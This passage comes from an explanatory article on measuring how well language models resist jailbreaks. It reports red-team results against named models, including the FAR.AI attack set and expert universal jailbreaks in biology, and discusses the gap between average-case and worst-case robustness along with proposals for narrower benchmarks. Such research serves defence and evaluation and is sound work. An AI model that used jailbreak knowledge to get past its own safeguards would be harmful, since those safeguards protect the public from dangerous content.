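### Whether the scores show progress

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, but they think the field has improved average-case robustness and barely changed worst-case robustness. A model may resist most known attacks and still fail against a new one.

The more recent measurements fit this distinction fairly well. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, as did the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while two competitors failed against hundreds. This is a real difference in resistance to easily obtained attacks, but it does not establish how robust the models are in the worst case, because the test excluded attacks that adjust to the target's replies. Newer versions also do not always improve evenly across fields. Expert attacks produced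 ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better overall in the other four fields.

Some researchers think adversarial robustness should be an easier problem for text than for images, because a language model only has to withhold certain content in all circumstances, whereas an image classifier has to label every image correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, so it is hard to define what the model must never produce and even harder to show that it will never produce it.

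For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with precise rules. For example, researchers could limit an attack to a fixed number of added words and choose a task where success can be determined without a judge. These rules would again give researchers an attack budget and a robustness curve, and let different groups compare their results directly. They would also exclude most of what a real attacker can do, as a norm bound does for images.
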